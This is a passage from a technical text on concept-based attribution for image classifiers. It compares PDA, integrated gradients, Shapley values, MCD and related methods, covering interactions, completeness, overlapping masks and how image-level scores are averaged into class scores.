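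$J_{AB}$ is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the two concepts needed together and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the duplicates. Its sign is the opposite of $m_{AB}$'s because $J_{AB}$ corrects the sum of the removal scores. Blücher and colleagues also define a "shielded" joint effect, $-J_{AB}$, which is positive for concepts needed together. Their shielded main effect of A is $\mathrm{PDA}_{A \cup B} - \mathrm{PDA}_B$, the effect of removing A once B is gone. A duplicate that scores 0 when removed alone scores 1 on this measure. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to find backup components in transformers. It proves that when other components are removed first, the change in a component's removal effect includes every interaction between that component and the removed ones.

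Blücher and colleagues use these effects to answer an old objection to PDA. Take two inputs that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an output of 1 if either input is 1. When both are 1, removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so each has a removal score of 0. Earlier researchers concluded that PDA wrongly scores both as irrelevant. But removing both lowers the expected output from 1 to 0.75, which gives a joint effect of 0.25 that does not appear in the single scores. Each input also has a shielded main effect of 0.25. When the joint effects of all groups of regions are included, the terms add up to the output minus its expected value. Five concepts have 31 such terms, but scoring only single concepts and pairs takes 15 removals.

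Blücher and colleagues calculated joint effects between superpixels in five images for a VGG16 that identifies bird species. The largest effects were between regions that also had high individual scores, while randomly chosen regions usually interacted little. This suggests testing pairs of high-scoring concepts first, but doing so can miss duplicate concepts, because each may score near zero when removed alone. Choosing some pairs by their IG scores reduces this risk.

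The scale used for the output can create interactions. Suppose a classifier has two classes. One logit stays at 0, and the other starts at 0 and rises by 2 for each of two concepts present. The concepts don't interact in the logit. The probability of the second class, however, is 0.98 with both concepts, 0.88 with one and 0.50 with neither. Removing one concept lowers it by 0.10 and removing both lowers it by 0.48, which is 0.28 more than the two separate drops combined. This joint effect makes the concepts look like partial duplicates. Blücher and colleagues prefer the logarithm of the probability, because independent pieces of evidence multiply and their logarithms add. Their argument requires averaging over many fillings, drawn independently for the two regions. With the single neutral filling in this example, the logarithm still gives a joint effect of 0.66 bits, while the logit gives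 0.

Fillings can also make two inputs look like duplicates when the function only adds them. Suppose that $f = x_1 + x_2$ and that the two inputs are always equal in the data, with 0 and 1 equally likely. At (1, 1), an inpainter given one input always restores the other, so each input scores 0, while removing both scores 1. Blücher and colleagues avoid this by drawing the fillings for both regions while both are hidden, even when they later put one region back. In this example, each input then scores 0.5 and the joint effect is 0. Using the same fillings for all three terms also reduces the random error.

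With other measures of importance, it is also easy to confuse features that carry similar information with features that interact. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) gives an example in which two features have a predictive power of 9 each but only 12 together. The shortfall of 6 from their sum comes entirely from the dependence between the features.

### Testing a part on its own

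Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, tried to solve the problem of duplicated evidence without calculating interactions. They removed parts of a picture of two zebras, such as a head or part of a body, and classified the altered pictures with five networks. AlexNet's probability for "zebra" stayed at 0.9999 in every version. DenseNet's fell from 0.981 to 0.971 in one version and rose slightly in the other two. Using logits instead of probabilities did not always help, so softmax was not the only cause of the small changes. However, every altered picture still contained some stripes. A mask over the stripes of both zebras would remove the duplicates together, and the problem would remain only if another concept also supports "zebra".

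Their method, contextual PDA, keeps one part and removes everything else. The drop in the output is the relevance of everything else, and the method divides it equally among the removed parts. It repeats this for every part and adds up what each one has received. For $f = \max(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ at (1, 1, 0), ordinary PDA gives every input 0. Contextual PDA works as follows, with 0 for removed inputs:

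1. Keeping only $x_1$ leaves the output at 1, so the other two inputs receive nothing.
2. Keeping only $x_2$ has the same result.
3. Keeping only $x_3$ lowers the output by 1, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ receive 0.5 each.

The final scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which look right, but they depend on how many irrelevant inputs there are. Without $x_3$, both remaining inputs score 0, as in ordinary PDA. With a second irrelevant input, the scores are 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.33, so the irrelevant inputs get credit. Only the ranking is stable, and Gu and Tresp acknowledge that it is the same as ranking the parts by the output each gives alone. That ranking fails when concepts are needed together. If the output is $x_1 x_2$ and a third input has no effect, all three score 1, because no input produces any output by itself.

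For photographs, Gu and Tresp's contextual PDA cuts out square patches, enlarges each to the network's full input size and classifies it separately. This is hundreds of times faster than PDA, but it assumes that the classifier recognises objects at any position and scale. In a picture of a tiger, PDA marked both the tiger and the grass as relevant, while contextual PDA marked mainly the tiger. This fits their explanation that when PDA removed a piece of the tiger, the classifier could still recognise it from the rest, though classifying an enlarged patch is a different test from removing that patch in place.

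Comparing a concept's effect on its own with its effect in the picture is more informative than measuring only one of them. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) makes this comparison for tabular data and uses it to label each feature. A feature is "amplified" if its effect is stronger in context, "redundant" if it is weaker because other features replace it, and "gated" if it is weaker because a condition is missing. The interaction value alone can't distinguish redundant from gated features. For example, if each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the interaction is −0.25 both for two duplicates that are present and for the product $x_1 x_2$ when $x_1$ is present and $x_2$ is absent. A ball that has no effect because there is no hoop is an example of the second case. On test functions with known answers, the interaction values never distinguished the two types,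 while Oh's labels identified them with accuracies of 0.74 to 0.76. Oh did not test images, where a ball alone on a grey background may be further from the training data than a picture with the ball missing.

### Pure, partial and full effects

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* describes these scores in one framework. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits a function into a constant, an effect for each input and an interaction for each group of inputs, which extends $m_A$, $m_B$ and $m_{AB}$ to any number of inputs. A region's pure effect includes only the terms that involve no pixels outside it. Its full effect includes every term that involves at least one of its pixels, and a partial effect includes a share of the terms that involve pixels both inside and outside the region.

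The PDA score of a mask is the full joint effect of its pixels, calculated with conditional fillings. Covering the mask with a constant colour also gives a full joint effect, but relative to a fixed baseline. IG gives partial effects, because it follows the Aumann–Shapley value, a cost-sharing rule, and divides each interaction among single pixels. Summing IG over a mask therefore adds up the pixels' individual shares and does not measure the region's joint effect. Contextual PDA ranks parts by the output for each part on its own. Subtracting the output for an empty picture from this output gives a pure effect.

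One of the paper's functions, $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1 x_2 + x_1 x_2 x_3$, shows the difference. In this example, all inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0. Concept A covers $x_1$ and $x_2$, and concept B covers $x_3$.

| Effect | Concept A | Concept B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| IG sum over the mask | 3.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| Full (removal) | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The output is 5, and only the IG scores add up to it. The last term, $x_1 x_2 x_3$, is the only one that contains inputs from both concepts. The pure effects leave it out, the full effects count it twice, and IG assigns two thirds of it to A and one third to B. The term $x_1 x_2$ contains only inputs from A, so all three methods assign it fully to A.

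Pure and full effects can have opposite signs. The paper gives the example of a language model that rates the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" lowers the rating on its own and raises it in context, because it reverses the effect of "bad". A visual concept could behave the same way, so a negative score for a concept shown alone doesn't mean it counts against the class in the full picture.

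The choice of filling is a separate decision. A fixed baseline ignores the data distribution, marginal fillings account for part of it, and conditional fillings account for all of it. With conditional fillings, even a function that only adds its inputs can have interaction terms if those inputs are correlated. A user who wants to know how the classifier combines two concepts should therefore measure their interaction with a baseline or marginal filling as well, even if the main scores use an inpainter.

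### Choosing the number to report

The appropriate score depends on what the user wants to know about the picture:

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| How much of the logit does each concept account for, if nothing may count twice? | IG sum over each mask, with one baseline for the whole picture and masks that don't overlap |
| How much does the output change if this concept is missing? | PDA of the whole mask, with fillings that don't restore the concept |
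| What does the concept add to what its surroundings reveal? | PDA with conditional fillings |
| Is the concept enough by itself? | Output with only the concept visible, minus the output with everything removed |
| Can another concept replace this one? | Joint effect $J_{AB}$ of the two masks |

If the user can compute only two scores, the IG sum and the removal score are a useful pair, provided both use the same baseline or filling. Vielhaben and colleagues compare concept rankings from IG and PDA for SSCCD, and such rankings can disagree without either being wrong. A concept with a high IG score and a removal score near zero probably has a duplicate, and removing the concept together with each of the others in turn can identify that duplicate. If the removal score is much higher than the IG score, the classifier probably depends on the concept in combination with something else, which may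 lie outside all the masks.

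## Which guarantees hold when concept scores are added within one image

The axioms behind integrated gradients (IG) apply to single inputs. Completeness, for example, requires the scores of all pixels to add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. A user who adds pixel scores into concept scores, and concept scores into a total, needs these properties to hold for concepts too.

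### Completeness, overlap and remainder

IG concept scores are complete if every pixel belongs to exactly one region. SSCCD's masks don't ensure this, because they can overlap and can leave pixels uncovered. The attribution on uncovered pixels is the remainder, $R_{\text{rest}}$. If $n_i$ is the number of masks that contain pixel $i$, the concept scores add up to

$$\sum_c R_c = f(x) - f(x') - R_{\text{rest}} + \sum_{i:\, n_i \ge 2} (n_i - 1)\, a_i .$$

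The overlap between masks and the remainder outside them can cancel in the total. Suppose the logit for "police van" is 21 for the picture and 1 for the baseline, a difference of 20. The livery mask scores 10, the windows mask 8 and the lights mask 2, which also add up to 20. The livery and windows masks share pixels that score 6, and the sum counts these twice. Together, the three masks account for only 14 of the 20, and the other 6 lie on the street, the sky and the rest of the van. A matching total is therefore evidence of completeness only if the user has also checked for overlap.

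SSCCD's five average scores for police vans add up to 20.3. Without knowing the overlap and the remainder, a reader can't tell what fraction of the logit these scores explain.

Prediction difference analysis (PDA) doesn't have this property even when the masks cover the image without gaps or overlaps, because removal scores count interactions between regions more than once. Adding a score for uncovered pixels doesn't solve this, since they can interact with the concepts too.

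### The other axioms

If the masks, baselines and fillings stay the same, linearity carries over to concept scores for IG sums and for PDA with plain differences, but not for PDA with log-odds, log ratios or relative drops. Suppose two classifiers give an image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and removing the ball lowers these to 0.6 and 0.2. The plain difference is 0.3 for both, and for a combined classifier that averages their probabilities (0.7 before and 0.4 after). The log-odds change by 2.58 and 2.00 bits for the two classifiers, but by 1.81 bits for the combined one, which is less than either.

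Sensitivity carries over in one direction. If the pixels in a mask never affect the output, the mask scores zero with both methods. But this guarantee applies to the region, not its name, so it doesn't separate "orange" from "round" when both masks cover the same ball.

Symmetry can fail for IG sums, as in the earlier product of four pixels, where the larger of two equally necessary concepts scored higher.

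Implementation invariance holds for any fixed mask, because both methods depend only on the network's outputs. It can fail when the mask comes from a hidden layer. In a network such as VGG16, multiplying one hidden channel by 5 and dividing its outgoing weights by 5 leaves every output unchanged but changes the angles that SSCCD uses. Suppose a concept lies along the first axis, and two cells have the feature vectors (10, 3, 1) and (10, 1, 2). Their angles to the concept are 17.5° and 12.6°, so the second cell fits better. Multiplying the third channel by 5 changes the angles to 30.2° and 45.1°, so the first cell fits better. A threshold could then select a different cell in each network, giving the concept a different score even though every pixel's attribution is the same.

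Whether this matters depends on the purpose. SSCCD is meant to describe a network's internal representation, and these two networks represent the picture differently. A user who wants to compare how two networks behave should score both with the same masks, such as human outlines, though these may not match what either network represents.

### Splitting overlaps and scoring everything else

To make IG scores complete again, the user has to decide how to assign the shared pixels to concepts and give the uncovered pixels their own score. The table applies several rules to the invented police van.

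| Rule for shared pixels | Livery | Windows | Lights | Shared region | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them twice | 10 | 8 | 2 | – | 6 | 26 |
| Divide them equally | 7 | 5 | 2 | – | 6 | 20 |
| Give them all to windows | 4 | 8 | 2 | – | 6 | 20 |
| Treat them as a separate region | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 20 |

The last three rules all satisfy completeness, but they disagree on whether livery or windows matters more. Each shared pixel can be assigned to the concept that fits it best, but then a small difference in fit can move a large score from one concept to another. Scoring each overlap as a separate region avoids this choice, but five masks can form up to 31 regions. Splitting also changes what the concepts mean. For example, if a wheel lies inside a car, assigning its pixels only to "wheel" turns "car" into "car without wheels".

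The "everything else" score takes no extra computation with IG, since the pixel scores already exist. Adding up the pixel scores outside the concepts is better than subtracting the concept scores from the total, because the subtraction would also include the error from using too few steps. As with any mask, the user should report the positive and negative sums beside the net score.

### Shapley values over regions

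Shapley values offer completeness for scores based on removal. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible. With $n$ regions in the set $N$, the score of region $c$ is

$$\phi_c = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{c\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{c\}) - v(S)\big],$$

which is its average contribution over every order of adding the regions. The scores always add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Suppose the logit is 2 with only the ball visible, 0 with only the hoop and 5 with both, and the rest of the picture always adds 1. The ball contributes 2 if it comes before the hoop and 5 if it comes after, so it scores 3.5. The hoop contributes 3 or 0 and scores 1.5. Together with 1 for the rest, this makes 6, the logit of the full picture. The removal scores would be 5, 3 and 1, or 9 in total.

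Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Explain Any Concept*, computed such scores for segments drawn by Meta's SAM. Scoring one image with the original ResNet50 took more than 24 hours at 50,000 samples. They therefore trained a small substitute model for each image, which takes a list of ones and zeros marking the visible segments and keeps the original network's last layer. This reduced the time to about four minutes. A linear substitute took 36 seconds but was somewhat less accurate in their tests.

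Each of these shortcuts weakens the guarantee. The scores from a substitute model add up to the substitute's output, which only approximates the classifier's. Sun and colleagues also draw separate samples for each segment, so the estimates need not add up exactly. Sampling complete orders of the segments would avoid this, because each segment's contribution would start where the previous one ended. Their formula also never hides pixels that lie outside all segments, so these pixels influence every prediction but get no score.

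In tests that revealed segments in order of importance, the method scored 83.4 on ImageNet, against 76.6 for the next best method and 68.8 for IG. The other methods had to use superpixels or other regions instead of SAM's segments, so the comparison supports the procedure as a whole but doesn't show that Shapley values caused its success.

A user with only a few concept masks can run the classifier on every combination and doesn't need a substitute model. Five concepts plus the rest of the image give 64 combinations, which take 631 runs if the hidden parts are filled in ten ways each time. Thirty segments would give more than a billion combinations. The larger problem is that many of these pictures, such as one with only the lights visible, look nothing like the training data.

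Shapley values also depend on how finely the user divides the regions. If the output is 1 when the ball and hoop are both present and 0 otherwise, each scores 0.5. If the segmenter splits the ball into two halves, and the output is 1 only when both halves and the hoop are present, each of the three pieces scores one third, so the ball gets two thirds. Symmetry holds between the pieces, but it again fails between concepts made of different numbers of pieces.

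Xu, Hou and Chen adapt the approach to microscope images of the colon, where structures lie inside one another, in *Explain Any Pathological Concept*. They call the earlier method suboptimal for overlapping structures and calculate separate Shapley values for cells, glands and tissue regions. On average, an image had 286 cells, 4 glands and 2 regions. Each level has its own total, so a user can't add a gland's score to the scores of the cells inside it.

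Their results also suggest how large a remainder can be. When they tested three classifiers on images of adenoma, a benign tumour, accuracy was 2% to 8% at the cell level, 87% to 98% at the gland level, and 94% to 99% at the region level. They don't explain in detail how they prepared the images, but the classifiers apparently saw only the segments of one level at a time. If so, the cells alone rarely produced the diagnosis, and their Shapley values divide up an output that mostly favours another class. This may be because the rest of the tissue is missing, or because an image showing only cells looks unnatural.

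*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) makes a more general objection to Shapley values, calling their use in explanations a prime example of a provable lack of rigour. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the faults to the function $v$ and proposes alternatives that avoid known problems. For concept masks, choosing $v$ includes choosing how to fill the masked region, so Shapley values are subject to all the difficulties of removing a region.

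### Splitting the feature vector instead of the picture

In Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), Vielhaben and colleagues avoid overlapping masks by dividing the network's activations among the concepts. MCD starts from the last convolutional layer, where each grid cell has a feature vector. Many networks average these vectors over all cells (pooling) and compute the logit from the average $\phi$ as $\phi \cdot w + b$.

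As in SSCCD, each concept is a subspace. MCD adds the orthogonal complement, which consists of all directions perpendicular to every concept. It then writes the pooled vector as a sum of one part from each concept and one from the complement:

$$\phi = \phi^1 + \dots + \phi^{n} + \phi^{\perp}.$$

Multiplying each part by the weights gives the concept relevances $r^l = \phi^l \cdot w$, and these satisfy

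$$r^1 + \dots + r^{n} + r^{\perp} = \phi \cdot w = \text{logit} - b .$$

Suppose the network has three channels, with $\phi = (3, 2, 1)$, $w = (2, 1, -1)$ and $b = 0.5$. Concept A lies along (1, 0, 0), concept B along (1, 1, 0), and the complement along (0, 0, 1). The only decomposition of $\phi$ along these directions is (1, 0, 0) + (2, 2, 0) + (0, 0, 1). A therefore scores 2, B scores 6 and the complement scores −1. These scores add up to 7, which is the logit of 7.5 minus $b$.

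The method has to find the parts jointly. Projecting $\phi$ onto each subspace separately, as SSCCD does to measure angles, would give scores of 6, 7.5 and −1. The total of 12.5 is too high because A and B point partly in the same direction, so the projections count some of the vector twice, as overlapping masks do.

The split has to be unique. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two subspaces share a direction and report that this was never violated in their experiments. This condition does not strictly guarantee uniqueness, because three different lines in a plane share no direction, yet there are many ways to write a vector in that plane as a sum of parts along them. This is unlikely to be a problem in practice, because their ResNet50 has 2,048 channels and they used on average about five concepts with 44 dimensions each, or about 210 dimensions in total.

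MCD can also apply the split to every cell before pooling. This gives each concept a relevance map, whose average over all cells is the concept's relevance. Two concepts in the same place can then have different scores, which is impossible when both are masks over the same pixels.

### Why the last stage must be linear

The sum works because multiplying the parts by fixed weights and then adding the results gives the same number as adding the parts first. Most layers don't have this property. For example, the ReLU, a common operation, replaces negative numbers with 0. If two parts contribute 3 and −2 to a channel, applying the ReLU to their sum gives 1, but applying it to each part and then adding gives 3 + 0 = 3. After such a step, there is no single correct way to divide the output among the parts.

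MCD's exact split applies to networks that end in pooling and one linear layer, such as ResNets, Inception networks and some vision transformers. VGG16 has further non-linear layers after its convolutional ones, so the split doesn't apply to its spatial features. For earlier layers, Vielhaben and colleagues suggest approximating the rest of the network by a linear function near the image, which would make the sum approximate. Using only the last layer before pooling limits the concepts to that layer's coarse grid and more abstract features.

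In a linear stage, concepts don't interact, so a concept's share of the logit, the effect of subtracting its part from the feature vector and its Shapley value are equal. This holds only for subtracting activations. Covering the ball in the picture can also change the hoop's and the gym's parts of the feature vector, because the earlier layers mix them.

### What MCD's completeness leaves open

Completeness doesn't show that the concepts are good, because the complement absorbs whatever they miss. Even a single useless concept would produce a correct total. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the class's weight vector the concepts cover:

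$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w^{\perp}|^2}{|w|^2},$$

where $w^{\perp}$ is the part of $w$ in the complement. In the example with three channels, $\eta = 1 - 1/6 = 0.83$. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", $\eta$ was 0.89 for a ResNet50 but only 0.49 for the same architecture with a different training procedure. To reach 0.5, that second network needed 4.8 concepts per class on average, or 147 if each concept was a single direction and all were perpendicular. A value of 0.5 doesn't mean that the concepts explain half the logit of every picture, since $\eta$ depends only on the weights.

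A concept's score also depends on which other concepts the user includes. If the user drops B from the example, the complement grows to include the second channel, and A's part of the vector becomes (3, 0, 0). A's score rises from 2 to 6, while the total stays at 7. Making the concept subspaces perpendicular would remove this dependence, but when Vielhaben and colleagues did this, only one concept contributed notably to the prediction, and the method no longer separated a golden retriever's head from its fur.

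The split between concept and complement also depends on how a network computes its output. Suppose there are two channels with activations $\phi = (2, 0)$ and weights $w = (1, 0)$, and a concept along (1, 1). The concept and the complement score 1 each. Multiplying the second channel by 3 and dividing its weight by 3 leaves every output the same, but the concept now lies along (1, 3) and scores 0.2, while the complement scores 1.8. MCD thus guarantees the total for a particular set of activations, but equivalent networks can divide that total differently.

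### Clearer segments in HU-MCD

MCD's concepts can be hard for people to recognise. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) introduce a modified version, HU-MCD, which replaces the grid cells with SAM's segments and passes each segment through the network separately. It hides the rest of the picture with a mask rather than a fill colour. The network receives this mask with the segment and, after its first layer, ignores activations that come only from hidden pixels. HU-MCD then clusters the segments' feature vectors into subspaces and scores them as MCD does.

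In one study, 41 participants saw a picture with one highlighted region and had to match it to one of five concepts. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with the superpixel method ACE, and 31% with MCD. Participants recognised half of MCD's concepts but found them hard to tell apart. HU-MCD also did better than both other methods when the researchers deleted concepts in order of relevance, and did better than MCD or about as well when they inserted them.

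Grobrügge and colleagues say that the relevances add up to the full logit. The equation guarantees this for each segment's own feature vector, but the layers before the last one aren't linear, so the relevances of separate segments need not add up to the logit of the whole image. If a classifier recognises basketball only when the ball and the hoop appear together, both segments may score near zero although the whole image has a high logit. HU-MCD therefore makes concepts much easier to understand but loses MCD's guarantee for the whole image, unless the user tests the sum separately.

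### Scores that are not meant to be added

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) calculates IG for the activations of a hidden layer, with zeros as the baseline. These scores are complete for any layer the user chooses, but the next steps do not preserve their total. The method keeps only the positive scores, rescales them, and weights each channel by how strongly it responds to example pictures of the concept. It also weights each location by the concept map before adding up the results.

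The same activation can count towards several concepts. If a channel has a score of 0.4 at one place, and weights of 1 for "car" and 0.8 for "wheel", it contributes 0.40 to "car" and 0.32 to "wheel". The total is 0.72, more than the channel's original score of 0.4. De Santis and colleagues say that users should not add scores across concepts or treat them as a decomposition of the prediction, because concepts can be correlated or contain one another. They add that the method can't show whether a set of concepts is exhaustive.

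In return, users can choose their own concepts, use earlier layers and compare concepts in the same place. One network mistook an ox in a picture for a Dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the score for "Dalmatian". However, the method discards negative scores, so it omits evidence against a class.

One experiment by De Santis and colleagues shows why a list of concepts may be incomplete. They trained a network on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, each tagged with the letter Z, T or C. The network learned to classify a picture as a zebra whenever it contained neither a T nor a C. The Z tag correctly scored almost zero, but no visible object represented the actual reason for the classification, which was the absence of the other two letters.

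### What complete scores cannot tell

Even when concept scores add up exactly, they leave much of a classifier's behaviour unknown. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without further assumptions about the model, scores from a complete and linear method aren't guaranteed to predict how a slight change in a feature affects the output any better than random guessing. IG and SHAP, a common method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

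"Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature must get the score it would get if its function were the whole model. This is a narrower requirement than the usual linearity axiom.

For example, suppose two models take a single input, which is 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline, and both models output 2 for the image and 0 for the baseline. By completeness, the input's score is 2 in both models. But as the input increases from 0.9 to 1.1, one model's output may rise from 1.8 to 2.2 while the other's falls from 2.2 to 1.8. The user therefore can't infer from the score whether a small increase in the input raises or lowers the output.

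The theorem extends this to many features. For any behaviour near the picture and any desired score, some model has both. The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around its value in the picture, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. The set of possible models must also include models that combine any such local behaviour with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues say moderately large neural networks meet this condition. The worst-case rates of correct answers over all these models, one for each of the two competing hypotheses, then add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin flip.

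Because this worst case includes models that no one would obtain by training on photographs, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. On tabular data and images, IG and SHAP were close to guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient could do better on simple tabular data, but on images all methods were comparable to guessing. The image tests used single pixels, so they are weak evidence about concepts that cover thousands of pixels, but the theorem extends to groups of features.

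Given this result, a user can't conclude from a livery score of 8 that slightly brighter livery would raise the logit, or from a street score of 0 that the network is insensitive to changes in the street. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then running the model on altered inputs. For example, a user could make the livery 10% brighter and read off the new logit. PDA with a fixed filling is a direct test of this kind, but only for the replacement the user tried.

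*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) examines a related limit on how well additive scores can predict the effect of inserting any subset of features. For $f = x_1 x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1, inserting either input alone changes nothing, and inserting both raises the output by 1. If the scores are $a$ and $b$, the errors for these three cases add up to $|a| + |b| + |1 - a - b|$, which is at least 1 for any $a$ and $b$. The IG scores of 0.5 each reach this minimum, while removal scores of 1 each give a total error of 3. A single score of 1 for the pair, counted only when both inputs are present, gives no error.

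You et al. prove that a polynomial with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ such groups, which may overlap. Overlap causes no double counting here because each score belongs to a whole group, not to its individual pixels. When features are scored individually, they find that the smallest possible total error grows exponentially with the number of features, partly because the total adds up errors over exponentially many subsets. These results apply to models built as sums of groups, so they don't prove that a given concept mask is the right group for an existing classifier.

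Agreement between several axiomatic methods is also limited evidence. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so two methods may agree because they share assumptions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if different models can perform about equally well. For example, livery and emergency lights usually appear together, so two equally accurate networks may rely on them to different degrees. A ranking that is correct for one network can then be wrong for the other.

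## From single images to a score for the class

SSCCD scores each test image separately and then averages the scores over the class. For police vans and the ResNet50, Vielhaben and colleagues obtained averages of 5.4 for livery and windows (a single concept in this network), 3.1 for emergency lights, 1.2 for tyres and underbody, 0.3 for street, and 0.02 for sky and other background. They cite *Instance-wise or Class-wise? A Tale of Neighbor Shapley for Concept-based Explanation* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) as a precedent for scoring images before classes. Neighbor Shapley measures concept importance with Shapley values instead of IG or PDA, and uses concepts discovered by ACE.

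Because the image scores come first, a user can combine them in several ways without running the classifier again. The plain average has a property that most alternatives lack. With IG, a single baseline and masks that don't overlap, the class scores and the average remainder add up to the average difference between the logits of the pictures and the logit at the baseline:

$$\sum_c I_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_{\text{rest}}(x_n) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[f(x_n) - f(x')\big].$$

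If the logit is 20 above the baseline in one picture and 10 above it in another, the class scores and the average remainder add up to 15.

### Which images to count

Suppose a class has four images. Concept A scores 0.2 in each, while concept B scores 0.7 in one and is absent from the other three.

| Concept | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean over all images | Mean over images with the concept |
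|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | absent | absent | absent | 0.175 | 0.7 |

A leads over all images and B leads over the images that contain the concept. If $q_c$ is the fraction of images that contain concept $c$, and $\bar{R}_c$ is its average score in those images, then

$$I_c = q_c\,\bar{R}_c.$$

For B this gives 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. The mean over all images therefore combines how common a concept is with how much it contributes when present. This is useful for seeing what the class logit usually consists of. $\bar{R}_c$ is better for finding rare but powerful cues, such as a photographer's watermark.

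Vielhaben and colleagues average over all test images, so an image with an empty mask counts as 0. Emergency lights score 3.1, well below the 5.4 for livery and windows. But if every image contained livery or windows and fewer than 57% contained lights, lights would have the higher mean when each concept is averaged only over the images that contain it. Readers need to know how often each concept appears to check this. The basketball concept that never reached its threshold has a mean of 0 over all images and no mean over images with the concept, because there are none.

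Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0*, average only over images that contain the concept. They modified an earlier concept method, ECLAD, to make it faster. ECLAD's own importance score needs one evaluation of the network per image for every combination of concept and class. With 20 concepts and six classes, that makes 120 evaluations, whereas the modified method needs one. It works as follows:

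1. Subtract every logit from every other and reduce the table of differences to one number, its overall size $g$.
2. Calculate the slope of $g$ with respect to each pixel.
3. Add up the absolute slopes inside the concept's mask.
4. Average this sum over all images in the dataset whose mask for the concept contains at least one pixel.
5. Divide by the score of the highest-scoring concept, so that this one gets 1.

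The score applies to the whole dataset rather than to one class, because $g$ treats all classes alike. It also measures sensitivity, since it does not multiply the slopes by a distance from a baseline.

Leaving images without the concept out of the average makes sense in fault detection, where the decisive features are rare. One dataset has six classes of textile with 300 images each, one of which shows punctured textiles. If punctures appeared only in that class, averaging over the whole dataset would divide their score by six.

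However, the rule is sensitive to false detections, since a single pixel is enough for an image to count. Suppose the puncture concept scores 1.0 in 300 images, and 300 others each contain a few stray pixels that score 0.02. The mean falls from 1.0 to 0.51, although the network's response to punctures hasn't changed. Posada-Moreno and colleagues found puncture detections in images of broken threads, at the point where the break begins, but they think these may be real, since a puncture can cause a break. Requiring a minimum area, such as 1% of the image, would remove the stray pixels, but the user should then report that minimum with the score.

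Counting an absent concept as 0 assumes that its absence has no effect. That assumption was false for the network that recognised zebras by the lack of a T or a C, and no method of averaging over masks can reveal such a case.

### Labelled or predicted

To score a class, a user can take either the images that people labelled as that class or the images that the classifier assigned to it. Suppose a test set contains 100 police vans. Livery scores 8 in the 70 vans that have it and 0 in the other 30. The classifier recognises all 70 vans with livery but only 10 of the 30 without it. It also mistakes 20 ambulances for police vans because of their stripes, which fall into the livery mask and also score 8.

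| Images | Number | Average score for livery |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "police van" | 100 | 5.6 |
| Labelled and predicted "police van" | 80 | 7.0 |
| Predicted "police van" | 100 | 7.2 |

Selecting images by prediction raises the score for livery because images with strong evidence for the class, such as livery, are more likely to be classified as police vans. The labelled set also includes police vans the network misclassified, so it is the better default for describing how the network handles police vans. The predicted set shows what the network relies on when it assigns the label. The scores for the 20 ambulances are worth averaging separately because their mean shows what these mistakes have in common.

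### Positive in some images, negative in others

A third concept, C, scores 0.6, −0.6, 0.6 and −0.5 in the four images. Its signed mean is 0.025, the lowest of the three concepts, but the mean of its absolute values is 0.575, the highest. C hardly changes the logit on average because its positive and negative scores nearly cancel, so the signed mean, which measures the net effect on the class, is small. The mean absolute value measures how strongly C affects a typical image, regardless of direction. This cancellation between images is in addition to any cancellation between pixels inside one mask.

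Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, define both averages. Their method explains why a classifier prefers one class to another, for example "beagle" to "English foxhound", so the output is the difference between the two logits, $z_a - z_b$. They take ten concepts per class from the layer before the logits of a ResNet50. Each is a direction in the space of activations, and the method approximates the activations of an image as a sum of these directions with non-negative weights. IG then divides the logit difference among the weights, with zero for every weight as the baseline. Given the scores $s_c(x)$ of concept $c$ over a set of images $S$, the two averages are

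$$\Gamma_c = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} s_c(x), \qquad \Gamma_c^{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} |s_c(x)|.$$

The set may contain, for instance, all images predicted as the first class, or only images that the classifier tends to confuse.

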